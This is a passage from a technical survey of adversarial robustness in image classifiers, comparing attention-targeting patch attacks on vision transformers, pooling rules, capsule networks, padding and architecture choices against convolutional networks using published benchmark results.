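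The usual check for gradient masking, an attack without gradients, would not have revealed this, because that attack was weaker than ordinary PGD. Patch-RS, which uses random search, left ViT-B with 49.8% accuracy, while PGD left it with 13.5%.

### Attacking the scores directly

Lovisotto and colleagues' attack, Attention-Fool, rewards high scores before the softmax shrinks their gradient. For head $h$ in layer $l$, it computes the average score that the $n$ queries give to the patch's token $i^*$:

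$$\mathcal L^{hl}=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{q_j^{hl}\cdot k_{i^*}^{hl}}{\sqrt{d_k}} .$$

The attack first rescales the queries and keys to an average length of 1 to make heads comparable. It then combines the heads and layers as $\log\sum_{h,l}e^{\mathcal L^{hl}}$, a smooth maximum, which lets it concentrate on the heads that are easiest to capture. A second version uses only the class token's query. Both versions add this term to the ordinary classification loss.

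They placed a 16×16 patch in the top left corner of each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, where it covered exactly one token, and optimised its colours, without restriction, over 250 steps of PGD. The table gives the accuracy under attack when the attention term targeted the class token.

| Network | No attack | PGD | PGD and attention term | PGD with momentum | Momentum and attention term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
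| ResNet-50 | 80.6% | 55.1% | – | 49.0% | – |
| ViT-B | 85.0% | 13.5% | 2.6% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| ViT-B, 384×384 images | 86.4% | 31.2% | 13.0% | 13.2% | 1.9% |
| DeiT-B | 82.0% | 36.0% | 33.7% | 16.8% | 13.1% |
| DeiT-B, 384×384 images | 82.0% | 58.8% | 57.2% | 41.7% | 40.6% |

On the larger images, the patch covers only 0.17% of the area but still defeats ViT-B almost every time. The attention term isn't always the most damaging part of the attack, though. Adding momentum to PGD does about as much damage as adding the attention term on ViT-B, and far more on DeiT-B. Once the attack has momentum, targeting attention gains 11 points on the larger version of ViT-B but only 1 on the larger version of DeiT-B. The other form of the term, which targets all the queries, made the momentum attack on DeiT-B slightly weaker.

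The comparison with ResNet-50 also depends on where the patch is placed. Lovisotto and colleagues acknowledge that a patch in the centre could do more damage to a convolutional network.

The clearest evidence that capturing attention can by itself make a model fail comes from DETR, an object detector that feeds a convolutional network's feature map into a transformer. Lovisotto and colleagues tested 100 images, attacking one of at least 625 tokens with a patch that covered less than 0.64% of each image. For the ResNet-101 version, a patch optimised with an ordinary loss lowered mean average precision, a standard detection score, from 54.4 to 31.8. Adding the attention term lowered it to 2.1, as did using the attention term alone, which does not depend on the detector's output. They excluded boxes that mostly overlapped the patch from the score, so the detector was missing objects elsewhere.

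The version built on ResNet-50 was harder to attack, still scoring 21.0 under the combined loss. With a smaller 48×48 patch, the attention term alone was no more effective than the ordinary loss.

### Patch-Fool and the strength of the patch

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Patch-Fool*, also choose where to put the patch. For each token, their attack adds up the attention it receives in the fifth layer, over all heads and queries, and picks the token with the highest total. It then changes the pixels of that patch to increase

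$$J_{\mathrm{CE}}+\alpha\sum_{l,h,i}a^{(l,h)}_{ip},$$

where $J_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the classification loss, $a^{(l,h)}_{ip}$ is the weight that query $i$ gives to the chosen patch $p$ in head $h$ of layer $l$, and $\alpha$ is 0.002. If the gradient of an attention term works against that of the classification loss, the attack removes the conflicting part.

The attention terms helped the attack only with this correction. On DeiT-B, the classification loss alone left 22.1% accuracy. Adding the attention terms left 63.5% without the correction and 19.0% with it. Choosing the patch by attention also helped little. On the smaller DeiT-S, a patch in a random position left 7.4% accuracy, compared with 6.3% for the chosen one. Most of the attack's power therefore comes from changing a whole patch freely.

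Lovisotto and colleagues tested Patch-Fool's attention loss with their own optimiser and a fixed patch position. The attack left ViT-B with 17.5% accuracy, compared with 3.1% for PGD with momentum and an ordinary loss. They attribute the weaker result to Patch-Fool's use of attention weights after the softmax, where the gradients are small.

Patch-Fool's more useful result shows when a transformer is easier to attack than a convolutional network. Fu and colleagues also limited how many pixels the attack could change, and by how much. The table compares DeiT-S with ResNet-50 on 2,500 ImageNet photographs.

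| What the attacker may change | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Every pixel, by a quarter of a brightness level | 53.7% | 35.0% |
| One patch, by up to 8 levels per pixel | 66.8% | 51.2% |
| One patch, by up to 32 levels | 45.8% | 35.2% |
| One patch, by up to 128 levels | 14.5% | 24.6% |
| One patch, without a limit | 6.3% | 24.0% |
| 0.5% of all pixels, inside one patch | 7.9% | 24.0% |
| 0.5% of all pixels, anywhere | 3.6% | 0.2% |

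DeiT-S holds up better against faint or scattered changes and worse against a strong change to one patch. This fits the way a token captures attention, since its weight grows little at first and then rises to most of the total over a few more units of score. But these tests mostly attack the whole network, so they don't measure how much of the drop comes from attention. The ranking also isn't universal, as DeiT-B and ResNet-152 are practically level with one unrestricted patch, at 22.1% and 22.6%.

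Adversarial training on faint changes to the whole image also gives some protection against patches. Fu and colleagues used a fast version that changed each pixel value by at most four brightness levels. Under a one-patch attack, it raised the smallest DeiT's accuracy from 4.0% to 22.5% and ResNet-18's from 12.7% to 23.5%, nearly closing the gap between them. With two patches, accuracy was only 6.3% for the DeiT and 11.6% for ResNet-18.

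### Limiting what one token can gain

PatchGuard's proof holds only if a patch can affect few positions in the last feature map. In an ordinary vision transformer, every token can attend to every other token from the first layer, so a patch can affect all 196 positions. A defence like PatchGuard would first have to restrict attention.

Another option is to limit the scores. LipsFormer, a transformer design, divides each query and key by roughly its own length, so their product lies between −1 and 1, and then multiplies the product by a constant $\tau$. This keeps every score between $-\tau$ and $\tau$, which caps a token's weight as the tanh does in ATT, the attention pooling tested on point clouds. With 196 tokens, the cap is 3.7% for $\tau=1$, 22% for $\tau=2$ and 99% for $\tau=5$. A low limit also stops attention from concentrating on a relevant token. And the limit applies to one layer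 at a time, so a patch could gain influence gradually over many layers. Lovisotto and colleagues expect attention rules other than the dot product to be less prone to this weakness, but they didn't test any.

### Pooling the tokens at the end

A transformer's last layer produces one output per token, and a pooling layer combines them. *Pool Me Wisely* compares six ways to do this, keeping the transformer frozen and training only the final classifier and any weights in the pooling layer. The accuracies below are for a small vision transformer, and the FGSM results come from a separate test on a pre-trained ViT. A higher attack percentage means the attack succeeds more often.

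| Pooling | Factor in the sensitivity bound | CIFAR-10 accuracy | FGSM success, 3 levels | FGSM success, 8 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class token | 1 | 90.4% | 18.6% | 29.4% |
| Average | $1/\sqrt n$ | 90.1% | 18.9% | 28.2% |
| Sum | $\sqrt n$ | 89.5% | 10.9% | 10.9% |
| Max | $\sqrt{\min(n,d)}$ | 85.0% | 20.3% | 26.0% |
| One learned weight per position | – | 90.9% | 16.9% | 25.6% |
| Attention | – | 89.8% | 13.9% | 14.4% |

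The second column gives one factor of a bound on how far the pooled output can move when the input changes slightly, for $n$ tokens with $d$ features each. The rest of the bound is the same for every rule and grows with the size of the query and key matrices. Lovisotto and colleagues also identify that size as a cause of capture. With 196 tokens and at least 196 features each, the factor is 1/14 for the average and 14 for both the sum and the maximum.

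Max pooling looks so sensitive here only because the proof measures changes to the tokens with the spectral norm, which records the change in the strongest direction alone. If the whole change is measured with the L2 norm instead, the factor for max pooling is 1, the same as for the class token, and the proof itself uses this bound as an intermediate step. *Pool Me Wisely* also treats a larger factor as a sign that a model can tell different inputs apart. An upper limit on how far the output moves can't show that, because a model that ignores its input satisfies the same limit.

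According to the bound, summation should be the most sensitive rule, but FGSM succeeds least often against it, and increasing the budget from 3 to 8 levels doesn't change the success rate. (The accompanying text gives budgets of 3 and 2 levels, but the higher success rates elsewhere in the table fit 8 better.) The attack itself is probably failing, because adding up 196 tokens can make the class scores so large that the predicted probability rounds to 1. The gradient is then zero, so FGSM leaves the image unchanged.

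Attention pooling may have a milder form of the same problem, since its figure rises by only half a percentage point on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 it rises from 29.5% to 32.9%, compared with 32.4% to 41.4% for average pooling.

*Pool Me Wisely* tests robustness only with FGSM, which is too weak. In Fu and colleagues' tests, twenty steps of PGD with a budget of little more than one brightness level reduced DeiT-S to 2.9% accuracy on ImageNet. The datasets differ, but if an undefended transformer withstands 70% of attacks at 8 levels, the attack was almost certainly weak. The final pooling rule also acts after the tokens have exchanged information in every layer, so it can't undo a capture in an earlier layer.

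### Capsules and the position that pooling discards

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of capsule networks, objected to pooling because it discards a feature's position. After four 2×2 max pooling layers, each remaining value could have come from anywhere in a 16×16 block. A network might then recognise a face even if its eyes and mouth are slightly out of place.

A capsule is a short list of numbers that describes a feature. In the original CapsNet for handwritten digits, the length of the list indicates whether the feature is present, and its direction can represent details such as position or tilt. Each low-level capsule $u_i$ has eight numbers. It makes a prediction, or vote, for every digit class $j$ by multiplying its numbers by a trained matrix:

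$$\hat u_{j|i}=u_iW_{ij}.$$

Routing by agreement then sets the weight of each vote. *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network* (Gu, Tresp and Hu, 2021) describes the steps as follows.

1. Add up the votes for each class, $s_j=\sum_i c_{ij}\hat u_{j|i}$, starting with equal weights $c_{ij}$.
2. Squash the result to a length below 1:
$$v_j=\frac{\|s_j\|^2}{1+\|s_j\|^2}\,\frac{s_j}{\|s_j\|}.$$
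3. Give each capsule more weight for classes where its vote agrees with $v_j$, by adding the product $v_j\cdot\hat u_{j|i}$ to its score for that class and passing the scores through a softmax.
4. Repeat. The class with the longest $v_j$ wins.

Here is an example with three capsules and two classes, A and B. Each vote is a single number instead of the usual sixteen.

| Capsule | Vote for A | Vote for B | First weight for A | Second weight for A |
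|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 2 | −1 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.29 |

Class A's length grows from 0.69 to 0.89 because the two capsules that agree about A get more weight for it. Class B's length grows from 0.20 to 0.37.

A capsule's weights add up to 1 over the classes, so one capsule can't take weight directly from the others, as a token can in dot-product attention. But an attacker can still change a capsule's votes, and routing strengthens whichever class is ahead, even if a single capsule put it there. Suppose the attacker changes the first capsule's votes from 2 for A and 1 for B to −2 and 3. With equal weights, A falls to 0.20 and B rises to 0.69. After one more round of routing, A is at 0.17 and B at 0.88.

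### Average pooling beats routing on distorted digits

CapsNet is considered robust largely because of tests on digits that had been rotated, stretched, slanted or shifted. The original comparison used a convolutional network that ended in fully connected layers and had no global average pooling. Gu and colleagues call this network a weak baseline. They trained networks on ordinary MNIST digits, stopped training each at about 99.2% accuracy, and tested them on AffNIST, a set of distorted digits.

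| Network | Parameters | AffNIST accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, fully connected layers at the end | 35.4 million | 66% |
| CapsNet | 13.5 million | 79% |
| CapsNet without routing | 13.5 million | 81.8% |
| CapsNet with shared vote matrices | 7.5 million | 89.0% |
| CapsNet with shared vote matrices, without routing | 7.5 million | 93.2% |
| Convolutional, global average pooling | 5.3 million | 94.1% |

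Removing the routing helps both versions of CapsNet resist attack. Of the changes to CapsNet, using the same vote matrices at every position helps most. Gu and colleagues show that, without routing, this is equivalent to a 1×1 convolution followed by global average pooling. CapsNet therefore improves as it becomes more like a network that uses pooling, which capsules were meant to replace.

Large filters also help. CapsNet scored 61.4% with 3×3 filters and 86.8% with 11×11 filters, so the original comparison favoured CapsNet, which had 9×9 filters while its rival had 5×5 ones. The squashing step seems useful, since removing it from the best capsule version cut accuracy from 93.6% to 80.4%, although that network was also worse on ordinary digits. *Explainability and Robustness of Deep Visual Classification Models* (2023) restates Gu and colleagues' conclusion and cites a separate finding that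 all the routing methods proposed up to then did worse than uniform or random routing.

The title of Gu and colleagues' paper is broader than its experiments, which used random distortions and so provide little evidence about adversarial examples. They left attacks out on purpose. They cite one capsule network that resisted attacks well and another study in which attacks fooled capsule networks as easily as convolutional ones, and they consider it difficult to draw a firm conclusion. *RobCaps* (Marchisio, De Marco and colleagues, 2023) treats distortions and adversarial attacks as separate threats when comparing capsule and convolutional networks.

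### Redrawing the image to detect an attack

Even if an attacker can fool a capsule network, its defenders argue, the network may be able to notice. CapsNet includes a second network that redraws the input from the capsule of one class, with all the other capsules set to zero. If an attack makes the classifier read a 3 as an 8, the second network tries to redraw the image from the capsule for 8. A detector rejects the input if

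$$\|x-r(x)\|>\theta,$$

where $r(x)$ is the redrawn image and $\theta$ is a threshold. A low threshold catches more attacks but also rejects more ordinary images.

An attacker who knows about the detector can search for an image that gets the wrong label and also has a small redrawing error. The second network was trained on unaltered images, so it isn't guaranteed to draw a proper 8 from a capsule that an attacker has manipulated. If it always drew convincing 8s, the altered image would have to look like an 8 to keep the error small, and the change would be noticeable.

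*Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks* (2021) tests this kind of detector. Its Vote-Attack manipulates the votes, the numbers that routing starts from. It was faster and more effective than an earlier attack on capsule networks, whether or not the networks had adversarial training, and many more of its adversarial examples got past the redrawing detector.

The detector isn't specific to capsules. Gu and colleagues point out that other networks can also reconstruct their input from one class's features, so a convolutional network with global average pooling could use the same check. Capsule networks still seemed more robust than convolutional ones under Vote-Attack, but the 2021 paper says it is too early to conclude that they are, since its own attack had just shown that the previous one was too weak.

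## Does convolution help or harm robustness?

Convolutional filters cover only a few neighbouring pixels at a time and use the same weights everywhere in the image. Some researchers blame these two properties for adversarial examples, while others expect them to limit the damage an attack can do. Vision transformers share these properties to a much lesser degree, so comparing them with convolutional networks is one way to test these claims.

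### How shift invariance can bring the boundary closer

A network is shift-invariant if its output stays the same when the image moves horizontally or vertically. Convolution followed by global pooling has this property if the image wraps around at its edges and no layer uses a stride. Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021) argue in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* that shift invariance can move the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes, closer to the images.

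Their theorem is about linear classifiers, which choose between two classes by a weighted sum of the pixels. For a signal $x$ of $d$ numbers, let

$$f_{dc}(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}x_i .$$

The classifier must give every circular shift of a training example the same label as the original. Such a classifier exists only if every $f_{dc}$ value in one class is below every value in the other. The widest possible gap between the classes is then the difference between the two closest values from opposite classes, and the classifier that achieves it gives every pixel the same weight. Over all shifts of an example, each weight multiplies each pixel once, so the weighted sum averages $f_{dc}(w)\,f_{dc}(x)$. Unequal weights make some shifts easier to classify and others harder, and the hardest shift limits the gap.

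For example, let one class be a white dot (1) on a grey background of zeros, and the other a black dot (−1). With four pixels and the dot always in first place, the signals are 1, 0, 0, 0 and −1, 0, 0, 0, and a boundary halfway between them is 1 away from each. If the dot can be anywhere, the classifier can use only $f_{dc}$, which is ½ for one class and −½ for the other, so the boundary is ½ away. In general the distance to the boundary is $1/\sqrt d$, or 0.036 for a 28×28 image and 0.0045 for a 224×224 one. To move a white-dot image to the boundary, an attacker only has to subtract $1/d$ from every pixel, which nobody would notice, whereas without shift invariance the attacker has to erase the dot.

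Singla and colleagues prove that an infinitely wide two-layer convolutional network with global average pooling learns the same equal-weight boundary from one image and its negative. When they trained real networks on the two dots, it took a change of about 1 to alter the fully connected network's prediction, but only about $1/\sqrt d$ to alter the convolutional network's.

### The pooling rule matters here too

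The theorem need not hold for networks with non-linear layers. The rows 1, 1, 0, 0 and 1, 0, 1, 0 have the same sum, so no shift-invariant linear classifier can tell them apart. A convolution that adds neighbouring pairs and subtracts 1, followed by a ReLU, gives 1, 0, 0, 0 for the first row and only zeros for the second.

The dots are also an unusually bad case for average pooling, which averages a single dot over the whole image. Suppose a network scores an image by adding its largest and smallest pixel values. It can do this with two filters and global max pooling, and it is just as shift-invariant. The white dot scores 1 and the black dot −1. The smallest L2 change that brings the white dot's score to zero lowers the dot to 0.5 and one other pixel to −0.5. This change has a length of 0.71, however large the image is. Training might not find such a network, but the example shows that shift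 invariance doesn't have to bring the boundary closer.

### Does this happen in trained networks?

On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures, Singla and colleagues found that fully connected networks withstood PGD better than shift-invariant convolutional networks with similar clean accuracy. Their best-controlled test used a single convolutional layer with 1,000 filters, each as large as the digit image. Without padding, each filter fits in only one position, so the layer is fully connected. Circular padding extends each edge of the image with pixels from the opposite edge, so the filters can slide. As the padding grew from 0 to 28 pixels, the share of digits that kept their predicted label after a random shift rose from 18% to 98%, and robustness fell. The filters had the same number of weights throughout, so capacity can't explain the drop in robustness.

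The evidence from larger networks is weaker. On CIFAR-10, AlexNet kept its prediction after a shift 35% of the time, while ResNets did so more than 75% of the time. AlexNet's accuracy fell more slowly as the attack grew stronger, but it was less accurate to begin with and differs from a ResNet in many other ways. None of these networks had adversarial training.

Singla and colleagues also found a case where the convolutional network is more robust. They made two artificial datasets with 2,000 numbers per signal. One contained random vectors at right angles to each other, and the other contained sine and cosine waves, with odd frequencies in one class and even frequencies in the other. The table gives the average L2 change needed to fool each network.

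| Signals and network | 50 signals per class | 100 per class | 200 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors, fully connected | 0.113 | 0.083 | 0.060 |
| Random vectors, convolutional | 0.033 | 0.029 | 0.024 |
| Waves, fully connected | 0.129 | 0.126 | 0.103 |
| Waves, convolutional | 0.272 | 0.251 | 0.326 |

A shifted wave is a mixture of the sine and cosine of the same frequency, both of which are already in the class, so shifting adds nothing new to separate. Shifting a random vector produces new directions that the classifier also has to classify correctly, and this brings the two classes closer together. Photographs probably lie somewhere between these extremes, so the theorem alone isn't enough to predict how much shift invariance reduces an image classifier's robustness.

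### Padding and the edges of the image

Most convolutional networks add a border of zeros to each feature map so that the filter can be centred on the outermost pixels. *On the Interplay of Convolutional Padding and Adversarial Robustness* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2023) examines where successful attacks change an image. On an undefended ResNet-20, APGD under an L∞ budget made larger changes near the edges than elsewhere, while Square, a gradient-free attack, made smaller ones. Most of these irregularities disappeared after adversarial training. Attacks can therefore use the border, but they don't seem to depend on it.

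They also compared four kinds of padding. The table shows ResNet-20 with 3×3 filters after FGSM adversarial training on CIFAR-10, averaged over ten runs.

| Padding | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 71.84% | 36.88% |
| Mirror image of the edge | 73.11% | 36.82% |
| Copies of the last pixel | 70.79% | 35.91% |
| Circular | 69.17% | 32.09% |

Mirror padding improves clean accuracy and barely reduces robustness. Circular padding is the worst choice, and it is the only option that treats every position alike, as shift invariance requires. The network with circular padding withstands attacks on 46% of the images it classifies correctly, compared with 51% for zero padding, so its lower clean accuracy doesn't fully explain its lower robustness. This fits the argument about shift invariance, although circular padding also places unrelated parts of the image side by side, which may also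 contribute.

Gavrikov and Keuper worry that AutoAttack favours zero padding because it starts with APGD, against which zero padding does best, and runs its other attacks only on the images that survive. This isn't a flaw in a test of security, because an image counts as broken if any of the attacks succeeds, whatever their order.

Removing the padding lowered accuracy under APGD from 40.2% to 38.6% and clean accuracy from 71.8% to 67.4%. It also shrank the last feature map from 8×8 to 4×4, which may explain part of the drop, since Xu, Zhang and colleagues found that smaller final maps reduce robustness. When Gavrikov and Keuper enlarged the images to restore the map size, accuracy under APGD fell further, to 31.5%, but the larger images also gave the attacker more pixels to change.

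The same experiments show why results for undefended networks can mislead. With ordinary training and a weak attack, going from 3×3 to 9×9 filters raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 8.5% to 39.2%. With adversarial training and the usual attack budget, the same change raised accuracy from 36.9% to 37.5%.

### Do local filters make a network rely on texture?

A small filter can detect fur or brickwork more easily than the outline of an animal or a house. If later layers rely on such local patterns, an attacker can paste in a patch of misleading texture. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, tested this with the Texture Patch Attack, which places up to four optimised texture patches on at most 10% of an image. They compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer of similar size. Both had about 77% accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs, but under attack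 accuracy fell to 19.7% for ResNet-50 and 47.7% for DeiT-S.

Most of this gap came from training. DeiT-S was trained with strong data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images, and ResNet-50 was not. The table shows ResNet-50's results when it was trained with the same augmentation. CutMix pastes a piece of one training image into another, MixUp blends two whole images, and RandAug applies random distortions.

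| Network and augmentation | Clean | Texture Patch Attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, none | 76.9% | 19.7% |
| ResNet-50, RandAug | 77.5% | 24.3% |
| ResNet-50, MixUp | 75.9% | 31.5% |
| ResNet-50, CutMix | 77.2% | 49.1% |
| ResNet-50, CutMix and RandAug | 76.7% | 52.4% |
| DeiT-S, all three | 76.8% | 47.7% |

A convolutional network trained on images containing foreign pieces therefore resists texture patches at least as well as the transformer. It still did better when the attack used ten patches, scoring 34.5% against the transformer's 28.9%. Gavrikov and Keuper cite earlier findings that adversarial training also makes networks rely more on shape.

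Bai and colleagues found that the transformer kept an advantage on unusual but unattacked images, such as blurred or stylised pictures, and they credited this to attention. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2022) then matched transformers on such images with purely convolutional networks, by cutting the input into patches, enlarging the filters and using fewer activation and normalisation layers. Two of these changes do worse under adversarial training than the usual convolutional design, so resistance to unusual images is a poor predictor of resistance to attack.

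### What locality and shared weights might protect

The locality of convolution is useful when a defence relies on it directly. PatchGuard, for example, uses small receptive fields so that an adversarial patch can affect only a few feature positions. In an ordinary deep network, the receptive fields cover the whole image, so most of this protection is lost.

Sharing weights greatly reduces the number of parameters. A 3×3 convolution from 64 feature maps to 64 others has 36,864 weights, whatever the size of the maps. If each map is 56×56, a fully connected layer between them would need about 40 billion. A network with fewer weights should be less able to memorise accidental patterns in its training images, which is relevant because adversarial training is prone to overfitting.

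Results from Bai and colleagues partly support this. When they adversarially trained DeiT-S with the recipe normally used for ResNets, without strong augmentation, its clean accuracy fell from 66.5% to 59.9% and its accuracy under 100 steps of PGD fell from 40.3% to 31.9%. They attribute the drop partly to overfitting and partly to an optimiser poorly suited to transformers. ResNet-50 reached 66.8% and 32.3% with the same recipe. Convolution therefore improved clean accuracy by 6.9 points when augmentation was weak, but made almost no difference under attack.

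### Matched comparisons on ImageNet

Bai and colleagues point out that early comparisons, which favoured transformers, often set a ResNet-50 with 25 million parameters against a ViT-B with 86 million. They instead compared two networks of similar size, DeiT-S and ResNet-50, both trained for 100 epochs (passes through the training images). When AutoAttack could change each pixel value by at most 0.001, about a quarter of a brightness level, the undefended DeiT-S had an accuracy of 22.1% and ResNet-50 17.8%. At four levels, the usual limit for ImageNet, both scored zero.

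They then used one-step adversarial training at that budget. The activation function was the deciding factor. ResNets use ReLU, while transformers use GELU, a smooth function of similar shape.

| Network | Activation | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.77% | 32.26% | 26.41% |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.38% | 40.27% | 35.51% |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.50% | 40.32% | 35.50% |

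With the same activation function, the two networks are equally robust. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because each network kept its own optimiser and augmentation after failing to train well with the other's. Bai and colleagues attribute the gain to GELU's smoother gradients, which let the attack used in training find better adversarial examples. Like ReLU, max pooling has abrupt changes of slope, but ResNet-50 has only one max pooling layer and a ReLU after nearly every convolution.

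*Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) compared a vision transformer with ConvNeXt, a modernised ResNet. It also varied the stem, the first part of the network, which shrinks the image. It replaced the vision transformer's 16×16 patches with four convolutions, each with a stride of 2, which together shrink the image by the same factor. It replaced ConvNeXt's usual 4×4 patches with two such convolutions.

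The next table gives accuracy under AutoAttack with an L∞ budget of four levels. Each row adds a change to the training in the row above.

| Training | ViT-S | ViT-S, convolutional stem | ConvNeXt-T | ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, from random weights | 31.8% | 34.4% | 37.1% | 37.6% |
| Starting from an ordinary trained network | 39.1% | 44.3% | 41.6% | 42.2% |
| With heavy augmentation | 39.2% | 44.0% | 46.5% | 47.5% |
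| 300 epochs instead of 50 | 44.0% | 48.1% | 48.6% | 49.5% |

The convolutional stem helps the transformer by 2.6 to 5.2 points and ConvNeXt by at most 1. ConvNeXt leads by 5.3 points with basic training and the standard stems, and by 1.4 points with the best training and convolutional stems. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.7 points because the test used 5,000 images. ConvNeXt-T also has about a quarter more parameters than the transformer.

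The order reverses under attacks that weren't used in training. In the larger versions with convolutional stems, ConvNeXt leads under L∞ attacks by 56.1% to 54.7%, but the transformer leads under L2 attacks by 56.3% to 49.1% and under L1 attacks by 32.1% to 23.3%. Singh and colleagues see no clear winner. A designer has a small reason to prefer ConvNeXt if the attacker is known to use the L∞ norm, and a larger reason to prefer the transformer if the norm is unknown.

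### Depth, width and the stem

Differences between convolutional designs can be larger than the difference between convolution and attention. Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Principles*, changed one part of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 at a time. For a network whose stages have $D_i$ blocks and a width of $W_i$ channels, they calculated

$$\text{width–depth ratio}=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\frac{W_i}{D_i},$$

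leaving out the last of the $n$ stages. Ratios between 7.5 and 13.5 worked best. ResNet-50 has widths of 64, 128 and 256 and depths of 3, 4 and 6, which gives a ratio of 32. Their version has widths of 36, 72 and 140 and depths of 5, 8 and 13, for a ratio of 9. It is deeper and narrower with about the same number of parameters.

ResNet-50 starts with a convolution with a stride of 2, followed by max pooling with a stride of 2. Peng and colleagues removed the max pooling and moved its stride into the following block. This raised accuracy under PGD at four levels from 30.59% to 33.08%, and clean accuracy by a point. Replacing the whole stem with a single convolution over separate 4×4 patches gained 1.09 points, or 2.61 when the patches overlapped as much as possible. Overlapping windows and slower downsampling both seem to help, perhaps by reducing aliasing, so the experiment doesn't show that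 taking a maximum was the problem.

The gains also overlap when the changes are combined.

| Changes to ResNet-50, added in turn | Clean | PGD, four levels | Gain under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.05% | 30.59% | – |
| Deeper and narrower | 57.85% | 33.87% | 3.28 |
| New stem without max pooling | 58.00% | 34.90% | 1.03 |
| Squeeze-and-excitation blocks | 60.22% | 36.43% | 1.53 |
| Smooth activation function (SiLU) | 62.02% | 39.65% | 3.22 |

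Squeeze-and-excitation blocks rescale each feature map by a factor computed from all the maps. Although the new stem is also wider, it adds only 1.03 points once the depth and width have changed. Each figure averages nine measurements with a standard deviation of at most 0.3 points, so the gain is real but small. Patch stems and fewer activation layers, which Wang and colleagues recommend for unusual images, did worse here than a convolutional stem and the usual number of activations.

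With a stronger form of adversarial training, all the changes together raised ResNet-50's accuracy under AutoAttack from 34.96% to 44.14%. This 9.2-point gain is over six times the final gap between ConvNeXt-T and ViT-S.

### What the leading networks have in common

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests networks with AutoAttack. In April 2026, convolutional networks held the first 43 places for CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of eight levels. Most were WideResNets, a 2016 design whose model names give the depth and a width multiplier. The table shows a selection.

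| Place | Network | Extra images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 73.71% |
| 3 | WideResNet-82-8 | 300 million synthetic | 71.59% |
| 4 | WideResNet-70-16 with the changes by Peng and colleagues | 50 million synthetic | 71.07% |
| 5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 70.69% |
| 37 | PreAct ResNet-18 | 100 million synthetic | 58.50% |
| 44 | XCiT-L12, a transformer | ImageNet | 57.58% |
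| 79 | WideResNet-34-10, by Mądry and colleagues | None | 44.04% |
| 82 | PreAct ResNet-18 | None | 43.21% |

The two PreAct ResNet-18 entries have the same architecture but differ by 15 points, because one had more training images and a slower, stronger training method. The transformer's low rank has a similar explanation. Its developers trained it on ImageNet, then adapted it to CIFAR-10 without the millions of synthetic images that the leaders used. When Singh and colleagues trained a large ConvNeXt the same way, it reached 58.17%, only 0.6 points more than XCiT-L12. Their smaller ConvNeXt scored 0.2 points less than the smaller XCiT.

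The leading network comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They kept the WideResNet and studied how the loss depends on the number of parameters and images and on the quality of the synthetic images. Training the network took over $10^{21}$ operations. Their fitted curves level off at about 90% robust accuracy. In a small test, people also scored about 90% on the attacked images, because some no longer looked like their original class. Reaching about 90% robust accuracy with current methods would take roughly $10^{30}$ operations, a billion times more. This estimate assumes WideResNets and the same kind of training, so a better architecture could lower it.

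None of the CIFAR-10 entries is dated later than 2024, which could mean that progress has slowed or that researchers have stopped submitting. A WideResNet-70-16 also leads the RobustBench list for CIFAR-100, with 42.66%.

The choice of attack can change the ranking. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, invites outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks. The second-placed entry is the leading network with an added operation that suppresses small variations in the features. It scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would put it first, but 73.10% when the attack replaces the operation's misleading gradient. Adding the same operation to Peng and colleagues' network raises its AutoAttack score from 71.07% to 72.08%, but an adaptive attack reduces the score to 68.94%, below that of the network without the addition.

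Convolution has no comparable lead on ImageNet. Among the large networks that Singh and colleagues list, their best ConvNeXt scores 56.28% and another group's Swin transformer scores 56.16%. By mid-2024 the record was just under 60%.

### How pooling compares with everything else

The next table compares the gain from changing the pooling rule with the other gains. The networks, datasets and attacks differ, so only large differences between rows mean much.

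| Change | Test | Gain in points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling instead of max | CIFAR-10, PGD | 0.9–1.4 | Zheng and colleagues |
| Max pooling in the stem replaced by a later stride | ImageNet, PGD | 2.5 | Peng and colleagues |
| Convolutional stem in a small vision transformer | ImageNet, AutoAttack | 2.6–5.2 | Singh and colleagues |
| WideResNet with seven times as many parameters | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | 3.4 | Peng and colleagues |
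| GELU instead of ReLU in ResNet-50 | ImageNet, AutoAttack | 9.1 | Bai and colleagues |
| Better training of a small vision transformer | ImageNet, AutoAttack | 12.2 | Singh and colleagues |
| A million synthetic images and longer training | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | 13.2 | Peng and colleagues |

The figure for GELU is probably somewhat high. Bai and colleagues gained 6.8 points under ten-step PGD by switching to GELU, while Peng and colleagues gained 2.5 from the same change to the same network with a different training method.

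Architecture also seems to matter less as the training data grows. The changes by Peng and colleagues improved WideResNet-70-16 by 1.31 points under AutoAttack with a million synthetic images, but by only 0.38 with 50 million. A standard WideResNet has no max pooling, so an attacker can't change which activations max pooling selects in the leading network, yet that network still misclassifies more than a quarter of the test images under AutoAttack.
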